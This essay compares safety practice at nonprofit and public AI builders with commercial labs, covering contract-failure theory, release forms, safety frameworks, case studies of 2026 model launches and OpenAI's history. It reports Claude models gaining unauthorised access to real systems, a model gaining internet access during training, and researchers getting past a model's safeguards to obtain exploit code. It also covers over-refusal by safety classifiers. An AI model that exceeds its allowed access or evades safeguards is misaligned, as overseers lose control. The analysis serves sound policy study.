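# Safety Practice at Public and Nonprofit AI Model Builders, Compared with Commercial Labs

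## Who builds AI models, and what a difference in safety practice would be

An AI model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from training. Developers run an algorithm over a large body of text or images that adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the program predicts that material well. For a language model, this stage produces a base model, which can continue a passage of text but does not reliably follow instructions. A second stage, post-training, trains it to answer questions and to refuse some requests. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, which few organisations can afford.

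Most organisations that can build AI models are companies. More than 90% of the notable models of 2025 came from industry rather than academia, according to United Nations University's summary of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses a dataset curated by Epoch AI. But nonprofit institutes, volunteer groups, university consortia and state programmes build models too. Many of them have no shareholders to repay, and they usually describe their work as a service to science or to the public. Economic theory gives some reasons to expect them to take more care than companies to keep their models from doing harm, such as helping someone write malware or make a weapon, and some reasons to expect them to take less.

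### Kinds of builder

Two facts sort the builders: who may keep a surplus if there is one, and who pays for the work.

A commercial lab is a company that answers to investors or owners who may take the profits. The best-known examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A nonprofit builder can also make a profit, but the law forbids it to distribute its net earnings to the people who control it, as the legal scholar Henry Hansmann explained in *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* (1981). It may pay them reasonable salaries, but it must keep any surplus and spend it on its purpose. Ai2, a Seattle research institute funded largely by philanthropy, and EleutherAI, which began as a collective of online volunteers, are nonprofit builders.

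In a public project, universities, state research centres or consortia build a model mainly with public money or on public computers. OpenEuroLLM, a large current example, is a consortium of 20 European institutions with more than 10 million hours of chip time on four European supercomputers, according to *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), an argument for publicly funded AI. A sovereign model is one that a state funds or sponsors to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. The term describes the funder's aim, not the builder's legal form, so a company can build a sovereign model.

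Real organisations fit these categories badly. BigScience, the research effort behind the language model BLOOM, trained on a French public supercomputer, yet Hugging Face, a company, led it. Mistral, a French company with investors, presents its open models as a contribution to France's aim of sovereignty in AI, as Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* notes. OpenAI started as a nonprofit and later took investors. Anthropic is harder still to place. Its founders set it up as a benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, and gave control to a charitable trust whose trustees must advance that purpose. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, therefore count it as a "nonprofit enterprise", in the same group as the brewer Carlsberg, which a foundation controls. Anthropic's investors can still profit from it, so by the test of who may take the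 surplus it is a commercial lab, though one with an unusual mandate. (A mandate is the purpose to which an organisation's charter, funders or owners bind it.)

### From hosted service to fully open model

Builders also differ in what they share when they release a model, and this determines much of what they can do about safety afterwards. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) orders the options from fully closed to fully open. The version below lists gated downloads as a separate option, while Solaiman treats them as a variant.

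| Release form | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | Everything |
| Hosted service | A website or app that answers prompts | Watch use, filter answers, block users, change or withdraw the model |
| Programming interface (API) | Access from their own software, sometimes with further training | The same, and cap the rate of use |
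| Gated download | The weights, after identifying themselves or accepting terms | Turn applicants away; very little once the file has left |
| Open weights | The weights, for anyone | Publish a warning or a newer version |
| Fully open | Weights, training data or the means to rebuild it, code and training recipe | Publish a warning or a newer version |

Developers lose the most control over a model when they go from offering it through an API to letting people download its weights. A developer cannot recall weights that people have copied, and anyone who holds them can train the model further and strip out its refusals. The Centre for Future Generations adds that users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, through ordinary further training, and that standard tests often miss the change. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that openness rules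 out many of the measures closed developers use to detect and disrupt misuse. Gating access to the weights helps only somewhat because, as Solaiman observes, approved researchers can share the file with colleagues who lack approval. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release began.

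Openness has safety benefits of its own. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the proceedings of a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners, argue that it lets independent people examine a model and build defences for it. How much they can examine depends on what the developer releases. In everyday use, *open-source* covers both models released with their training data and models released as weights alone, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out. With the weights alone, outsiders can probe what the model does, but they need the training data to trace a dangerous answer to the documents behind it or to check a developer's statement that it removed hazardous material before training. Tan and colleagues complain that the companies behind most powerful "open" models largely fail to describe that data.

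### Evaluation, disclosure and restraint

Evaluation is the testing a builder does on a model, mainly before release. Some evaluations measure ordinary faults such as bias or false statements. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the model could materially help someone do severe harm, for example with a pathogen or a cyberattack. In red-teaming, testers try to make the model misbehave.

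Disclosure is what the builder publishes, usually in a model card or system card that states a model's uses, limits and test results. Solaiman separates the material that helps outsiders analyse risk, such as training data and evaluation results, from the material that helps them rebuild the model, such as code and configuration settings. A builder can publish much of one and little of the other. Calling a builder simply "transparent" would hide the difference between a company that issues a long system card full of hazard tests but says almost nothing about its data, and a university consortium that publishes every document it trained on but never runs a hazard test.

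Restraint means delaying, limiting or declining a release or a training run because of risk. In an early example, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and studied possible harms between releases. In 2025 it postponed an open-weight model, citing safety concerns. Several companies have also written restraint into frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the company will apply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a dozen of these frameworks. Meta's rules out releasing a model in the "high" risk tier and requires the company to stop developing one in the "critical" tier. The framework of Naver, a South Korean internet company, also rules out deploying a high-risk system.

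Restraint is the hardest of these practices to observe from outside. A builder can shelve a model without telling the public, and a builder whose tests found nothing alarming had no reason to hold back. Written promises are weak evidence of restraint because the frameworks are voluntary and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside checks on whether companies follow them remain limited. An actual delay with a stated reason is stronger evidence.

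### The case that legal form matters

Hansmann made the best-known argument for expecting nonprofits to behave differently in the 1980 paper *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*, and restated it a year later. Nonprofits in a sense sell services, as companies do. A donor to a relief charity, for example, is buying relief for somebody else. Hansmann starts by asking why a company doesn't sell that relief.

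Suppose a for-profit company promised to deliver a hundred pounds of dried milk to hungry children in Africa for every ten dollars it received. The customer never meets the children and has no simple way to check the delivery. The owners could send less milk, or bad milk, and pocket the difference. A charity's managers face less temptation because the law does not let them pocket it. Hansmann called this ban the nondistribution constraint. He used the term *contract failure* for the situations where the ban helps because buyers cannot police producers through ordinary contracts. A patient too ill to judge a nursing home is in a similar position to the milk company's customer. In both cases, a nonprofit's charter acts as a second and broader contract, which commits it to spend all its income on the service.

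Model safety looks like a candidate for contract failure. A customer can read that a developer tested whether a hosted model would help with biological weapons, but can hardly tell how hard the testers tried. Most of the people a misused model would injure are also not its customers. If a commercial lab skimped on such tests, its owners would keep the savings. A nonprofit's managers could skimp too, but the money would have to stay in the organisation.

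Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) later asked why an entrepreneur would choose to start a nonprofit. They modelled the choice as a commitment: founders who give up the right to take profits make their promises of quality easier to believe. Hwang and Lund think contract failure explains too little, since nonprofits also own breweries and furniture makers, whose customers can judge the goods for themselves. They propose that a strong purpose can substitute for shareholder control by giving managers direction and motivating staff, and that it makes an organisation more stable. As part of their evidence, they cite American hospitals, where about 0.9% of for-profits close each year and the rate for nonprofits is 0.7 percentage points lower. If Hwang and Lund are right, the content of the purpose matters at least as much as the ban on distributing profits.

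In *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (1982), an early critique of Hansmann, the legal scholar Ira Mark Ellman argued that donors and customers have different problems, and that contract failure properly describes the donors' problem. Noncommercial AI builders mostly give their models away, so the party that needs assurance is the foundation or ministry that paid. The nonprofit form assures that funder that its money went to the stated purpose. That purpose may be open science or a model that handles the national language well, so the form protects safety testing only to the extent that the mandate includes it.

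### The case for the opposite prediction

Hansmann also saw drawbacks in the nonprofit form. Without a profit motive, managers have less reason to be efficient or to respond to customers, and nonprofits struggle to raise capital because they cannot issue shares. Regulators often enforce the nondistribution constraint poorly. Hansmann concluded that the nonprofit form is better than the for-profit form only where contract failure is fairly severe.

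*Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026), an article in the American Business Law Journal, goes further and denies that nonprofits are more trustworthy in general. It argues that managers value leisure as well as income, and that poor quality saves effort as well as money, so a nonprofit manager who cannot keep any profit still gains by doing less. This matters for safety testing, which is slow, skilled work that users rarely see. But the argument assumes that managers care little about the mission, which may not be true of people who turn down company salaries to build free models.

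Lack of money is a simpler obstacle. Tan and colleagues, who favour public AI, concede that openly released models are often less safe than closed ones, because red-teaming, post-training and monitoring need sustained investment that volunteer communities and underfunded organisations cannot reliably provide.

Noncommercial builders also don't face the same market pressure. François and colleagues write that where regulation is missing or unsettled, reputational risk often remains a key motive for adopting safety measures. A company that sells to banks and hospitals can lose those customers over a scandal, while a research consortium has fewer users, none of whom pay. Tan and colleagues report that in January 2026 people downloaded Meta's Llama 3.1-8B from Hugging Face about 6 million times a month, compared with 900,000 for EleutherAI's Pythia models and 170,000 for Ai2's Olmo 3-7B. Low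 use also means that fewer people can be harmed, so the weaker market pressure may matter less than it first appears.

Funders such as foundations and ministries could in principle supply the missing pressure, but they can count models, papers and downloads much more easily than they can credit a grantee for a hazard test that found nothing or a release that never happened. This is contract failure again, with the funder as the buyer who cannot judge what it is paying for. A builder that depends on its next grant then has a reason to put its effort into work that funders can easily count.

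Competition still pushes companies to release models early, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the argument that developers' incentives are poorly suited to thorough risk assessment.

### What each prediction would lead one to observe

If Hansmann's reasoning carries over to AI, noncommercial builders should test more than commercial labs relative to their budgets. They should also publish results that embarrass them and sometimes hold back a model that a company would have released. An organisation that gave up nonprofit control should become less careful, other things being equal. If the opposite prediction is right, noncommercial builders should run few dangerous-capability evaluations, do little red-teaming or follow-up after release, and almost never delay a release.

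Evaluation and restraint are better evidence than disclosure for deciding between the two predictions. A trustworthy nonprofit would publish its data and code, but so would one that wanted to please a funder who values open science.

Comparing noncommercial builders directly with commercial labs would mislead, because the two groups also differ in the size and openness of their models. When Solaiman charted language models by original release method, those under six billion parameters were generally more open, and the more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. The most open systems came from smaller organisations founded to be open. Public money has not removed the difference in size. Tan and colleagues say that Europe's national language projects split limited resources so finely that none had the computing power for a frontier model, meaning one among the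 most capable of its time. Regardless of its charter, a builder has little reason to test whether its model could help with a weapon if the model is too weak to do so, and a builder that publishes its weights cannot monitor their use even if it wants to.

Companies also differ widely from one another. In May 2025 Anthropic, which keeps its weights closed, warned that its model Claude Opus 4 might give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That same month the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its updated R1 model with minimal constraints, though R1 scored higher than Claude Opus 4 on the aggregate benchmarks that the Centre for Future Generations consulted. Those benchmarks do not measure weapons risk directly. Both developers are companies, so the profit motive alone cannot explain the contrast. The fairest comparison for a nonprofit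 or public builder is therefore a company that releases open-weight models of similar size, rather than one that hosts a frontier model.

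## What commercial labs do before and after releasing a model

The most careful companies spend thousands of hours attacking their own safeguards before a launch, while several others publish model weights and have no safety framework. The careful companies show what is possible with a large budget and a hosted service, but the open-weight companies are a fairer comparison for most nonprofit and public builders.

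### One model from testing to release

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. The company based this split on tests of three dangerous capabilities and reported the tests in a system card.

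One concerned chemical and biological weapons, for which Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), has two thresholds. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could help someone make a known weapon, and a model with "CB-2" capabilities could help make a new one. In the card, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, and its own staff judged that the model had not reached CB-2. The company called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

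The RSP also has a threshold for automated AI research, because a model that could replace a lab's researchers might speed up AI development beyond anyone's control. Anthropic found Mythos 5 well below the level of its human engineers. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran its own tests and got results consistent with that finding. When Anthropic assessed an earlier model, Mythos Preview, for the same ability, it gave the model research tasks, surveyed its own staff, wrote up cases where the model fell short of the company's scientists, and checked whether its overall ability was ahead of the trend, according to the model's card.

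The third capability was carrying out cyberattacks. On tests of skills such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), Mythos 5 scored much higher than Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model, and modestly higher than Mythos Preview.

Anthropic responded mainly by building safeguards around Fable 5. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on these safeguards. The most important are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block the model when a request or an answer looks dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to block some requests that are probably harmless, and made this safety margin larger than in any earlier launch. Someone who tricks a classifier is then likely to reach only the harmless material inside the margin. The drawback is over-refusal, where the model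 turns away harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

The US government, the UK's AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams then spent thousands of hours in total trying to break these defences, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. The company also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to study attacks, and it admitted that this policy reduced customers' goodwill.

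Safety work continued after release, and it sometimes loosened restrictions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they stopped too much legitimate work, though the model still refuses dual-use subjects such as virology and toxicology. That month the company also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). On 30 July it had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In the September card for the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about model behaviour during cybersecurity evaluations.

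Anthropic released the newest pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November. Organisations can now apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Two days after the launch, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). His review covers the card's sections on biological threats and cyberattacks, as well as METR's report on the model.

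OpenAI's framework sets a "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, and *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains why the company thought its new model fell short of it. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI also used its own models to search for universal jailbreaks, which took more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, or about 80 years on a single chip. Few nonprofit or public builders could devote that much computing to one kind of test.

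An open-weight builder with enough money could copy the capability tests, but not the classifiers, the data retention or the August adjustment, which all require a hosted service.

Outsiders have limited means of checking any of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. At the highest level, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. METR's agreement with Anthropic is therefore evidence, but it rests on a fairly shallow check.

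### What companies promise on paper

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies had published since a 2024 summit in Seoul. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall was in measures that at least one competitor had already promised to take.

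Some of the gaps directly affect whether a company would restrain itself. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often left unclear who had the final say. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive risk officer.

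These scores are based on companies' documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The benchmark is also strict for a young industry. Stelling and colleagues checked whether commitments were present rather than how good they were.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring conduct. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight promises to the US government, for example to red-team their models and to protect unreleased weights from theft. Wang and colleagues split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%.

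The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers. The average score for weight security was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero, including Meta and Stability AI, which both release open weights. A company that plans to publish its weights has less reason to guard them, but it still needs to prevent leaks until it has finished testing. The lack of published evidence doesn't prove neglect here either, because companies had mostly not promised to publish it and may have good reasons to keep security measures secret.

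### How the promises change

A commitment gives little assurance if the company can change it without saying so. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every retrievable public version of the same twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. For each material change, such as a looser threshold or a weaker verb, Zhu asked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision would learn of it.

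The strict rate of silent revision is the share of material changes that the company's account either leaves out or mentions only vaguely, for example by saying that requirements for safeguards had changed. The lenient rate counts only the changes left out altogether. Companies gave some account of eight of the twelve revisions. In those eight, Zhu counted 392 material changes, of which 118 went unmentioned and another 134 were mentioned only vaguely, so the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%. The other four revisions were all by xAI, which published no account of them.

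Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold for AI research as substantially accelerating progress, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. The revised text gives no number and refers only to "historical rates", though the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

About three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies omitted 70% of these changes from their accounts of the revisions or mentioned them only vaguely, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Companies also added 173 new commitments in the same revisions, including 57 in Meta's 2026 revision. When these additions are counted, weakenings make up just under half of all changes.

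Zhu acknowledges a weakness in the coding. Claude models did the first pass and all the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded independently. Claude is also made by a company in the sample. The models' coding often differed from Zhu's on what counts as a vague mention, though on a sample of fifty items two other Claude models produced strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%. The exact percentages are uncertain, but the finding that companies leave many changes out of their accounts seems reliable.

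### The spread among companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 across 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded the companies on that evidence. The table gives each company's overall grade and its grades in three of the six areas on which the overall grade is based.

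| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
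| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, which have all released open-weight models, take four of the five lowest places. None has published a full safety framework, and the experts failed all four on risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability evaluations and outside testing. A company could do all of this before releasing a model's weights, so open release doesn't excuse the omissions. xAI, which mainly sells a hosted service, also received a low grade and fell from fourth place to seventh.

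Location explains less of the difference between companies than one might expect. The three failing companies come from the United States, China and Europe, and Mistral, the European one, finished last even though the European Union leads in AI safety regulation.

The index is slanted in ways that affect comparisons with noncommercial builders. Companies earn credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Another indicator covers preventing users from disabling safeguards through further training, which an open-weight developer can hardly do. Because the experts relied mostly on public information, a company that tests its models but doesn't disclose it gets roughly the same grade as one that never tests. Still, the companies with the lowest grades gave outsiders very little reason for confidence.

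### A safeguard that survives a download

Moonshot, a Chinese company that the index does not cover, released the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. To limit misuse, it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, a technique called data filtering. Users can strip refusals out of downloaded weights, but restoring knowledge the model never learned is harder, because they would have to find the material and train the model on it.

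The removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Even after filtering, the model scored 48 points higher than the company's previous model, which scored 33%. Much of hacking skill is probably ordinary programming and reasoning skill, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product.

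This was modest but real restraint. Moonshot gave up some measured ability, and it published the weights on 4 November, twelve days after the release. The decision did little harm to its standing among open models. Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that on 3 December K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on a broad index of capability. Nothing in the reporting suggests that a regulator or a rival forced the decision.

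Data filtering doesn't require a hosted service or a permanent monitoring team, so a university consortium or a nonprofit could do it too. K3.1 Pro is therefore a more useful comparison for them than Fable 5.

### Who decides to hold a model back

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause on its own if its models approached a red line before adequate safeguards were ready. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped such pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some of the companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

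If a careful company stops and careless ones continue, the most capable models will come from the careless ones, which is a serious argument for the change. But a company has the most reason to break its own safety rules when rivals are pressing ahead, so a pledge that lapses then gives no protection when it is most needed. Reviewers for the index complained of a "moving goalpost". Zhu found that Anthropic had explained at length why it loosened its unilateral commitments, but that its account omitted 27 of the revision's 86 material changes and mentioned another 31 only vaguely. One of the omitted changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

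Anthropic made the decision because of its rivals, and the charitable trust that controls the company did not prevent the change. The episode shows that a company with a public purpose can still retreat from a written safety promise. It does not show that the trustees neglected that purpose, since they may have agreed that pausing alone would do no good.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Under their conditions, several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. The Future of Life Institute points out that neither company offered to slow or pause first.

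Commercial labs still showed restraint in practice after their promises weakened. In April 2026, two months after the RSP change, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive work. The model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance, sometimes for under $50 a run. A general release would presumably have earned more money. In September, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models for eleven days after one of them gained limited internet access.

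In June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Anthropic said this recalled a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Researchers at Amazon, which also builds AI models, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and a report of their finding reached the government. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. When it repeated the exercise, every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's older Kimi K2.7. It argued that applying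 the same standard to everyone would halt all new frontier releases, and that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published its order. The public account of the government's reasoning therefore comes largely from Anthropic, the company it restricted.

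OpenAI faced the same pressure before its launch. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of partners. The Next Web (2026) reported that officials approved access customer by customer, which went further than the voluntary review set up by a presidential order on 2 June. OpenAI had concluded that Sol was below its Critical threshold, so its framework did not require such a narrow release. It did cite uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for releasing it in phases, but objected to government approval of users as a lasting arrangement.

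The government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company had also agreed to report security risks and to coordinate with the government on future model releases. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

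The order took effect within hours because Anthropic ran the model on servers it controlled. If the company had published the weights, the order would not have stopped people from using copies they had already downloaded.

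## OpenAI before and after it took investors

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, then took investors with a cap on their returns, and later removed the cap. It built AI models throughout, so we can compare its safety practice before and after these changes within a single organisation. But almost everything else about OpenAI changed over the same years, which complicates the comparison.

### The nonprofit and its charter

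When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it announced that its funders had committed $1 billion, that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, and that it would share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015). The founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to the original announcement, which Conn (2015) reposted the same day in *OpenAI Announced*. The copy now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely".

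In its 2018 charter, OpenAI took on the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also made an unusual promise to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

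The charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI, on the grounds that advocacy alone would achieve too little. Doing so was expensive, and OpenAI later said the nonprofit had received about $130 million in donations, far less than the $1 billion its funders had committed.

### GPT-2 in four stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages. The model could continue a prompt for several paragraphs, and on familiar topics about half of its attempts were reasonable. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses that worried OpenAI's researchers, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code, and released only a much smaller version. It knew that others could rebuild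 GPT-2, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss what they should publish.

In May it replaced the refusal with a schedule, as MIT Technology Review reported, and called this "staged release".

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | OpenAI is still purely a nonprofit |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI has had a for-profit company for two months |
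| August | 774 million | Microsoft invested the month before |
| November | 1.5 billion | Other groups have already released larger models |

Between releases, OpenAI watched for misuse and worked with four outside research institutions. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. An extremism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that it could then produce propaganda for them. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but thought a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy.

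By November OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no strong evidence of actual misuse, and it conceded that it could not know of every threat. Readers in Cornell's study gave the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, and the small increase from 6.72 for the August version made OpenAI more willing to release it. One weakness of this reasoning is that a developer that compares each model only with the previous one can approve several small increases that add up to a large one. The May version had scored only 6.07.

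The delay gained little time. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published their own version of the full model in *OpenGPT-2* before OpenAI released the original. Another researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish a replica in defiance of OpenAI but changed his mind after discussions with the organisation and others, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

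Many machine-learning researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called it a fear-mongering publicity stunt. Hugh Zhang made a more careful case against it in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Zhang argued that society has to restrict destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, but that deceptive ones lose much of their power once people know they exist. Few people still treat a photograph as proof, Zhang reasoned, because they know about Photoshop. Zhang therefore thought OpenAI should have publicised GPT-2's abilities and released it, perhaps after a short delay with a fixed end date. Zhang also feared that other labs would copy the secrecy.

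*OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, defended the decision and stressed how large an advance GPT-2 was. It cited results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage. The previous best model had an error score of 99 and GPT-2 scored 8.6, while people score about 1 or 2.

OpenAI worked with outside partners for nine months, mostly after the headlines had faded, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that it was seeking publicity. Zhang's fear of a precedent has held up better, since OpenAI later gave safety as a reason for keeping far more powerful models closed. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls the original worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, its policy of releasing successive models so that society can adapt to each. Altman had the benefit of hindsight.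 In February 2019 nobody knew how people would use such a model, and OpenAI lost very little by waiting.

Other groups, with and without investors, also held back models of similar size that year. Hugging Face, a company, decided not to release the large GPT-2 model in a demonstration. Researchers at Ai2, a nonprofit, and the University of Washington withheld the large versions of their own model, Grover. The Israeli company AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator.

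### From capped profit to closed models

On 11 March 2019, less than a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI set up a for-profit company to raise money. It expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff (OpenAI, 2019). Fortune (2019) reported that the nonprofit was at a disadvantage to corporate labs whose parent companies own cloud computing businesses, because those labs don't pay market rates for server time. Elon Musk, initially the biggest donor, had also cut back his commitment in 2018.

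The new company capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors. Anything beyond the cap belonged to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. In Hansmann's terms, OpenAI had loosened the ban on distributing profits without abolishing it.

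GPT-3 followed in 2020, with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI described the model in a paper but kept the weights and offered it only through an API, its first commercial product. It explained that the product would help to pay for research, that few others could run so large a model, and that it could cut off users who misused an API. Commercial and safety motives both favoured a closed model, so the decision says little about which motive counted for more. (Volunteers at EleutherAI soon began building open models of the same type.)

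With GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed less than before about how it built its models and more about the harm they might do. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Chatham House, a British policy institute, complains that OpenAI did not provide even basic documentation of GPT-3 and GPT-4. This is fair about GPT-4's training but not about its testing, since OpenAI published a long system card and had more than 50 outside experts probe the model, including a team that tested whether it could copy itself and acquire resources without human help.

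### Who controls the company

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's employees, and more than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave. Many of them were expecting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

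Microsoft had no seat on that board. It had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by 2024, according to the Fletcher School at Tufts University. The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but it could not keep him out when investors and staff could take the work elsewhere.

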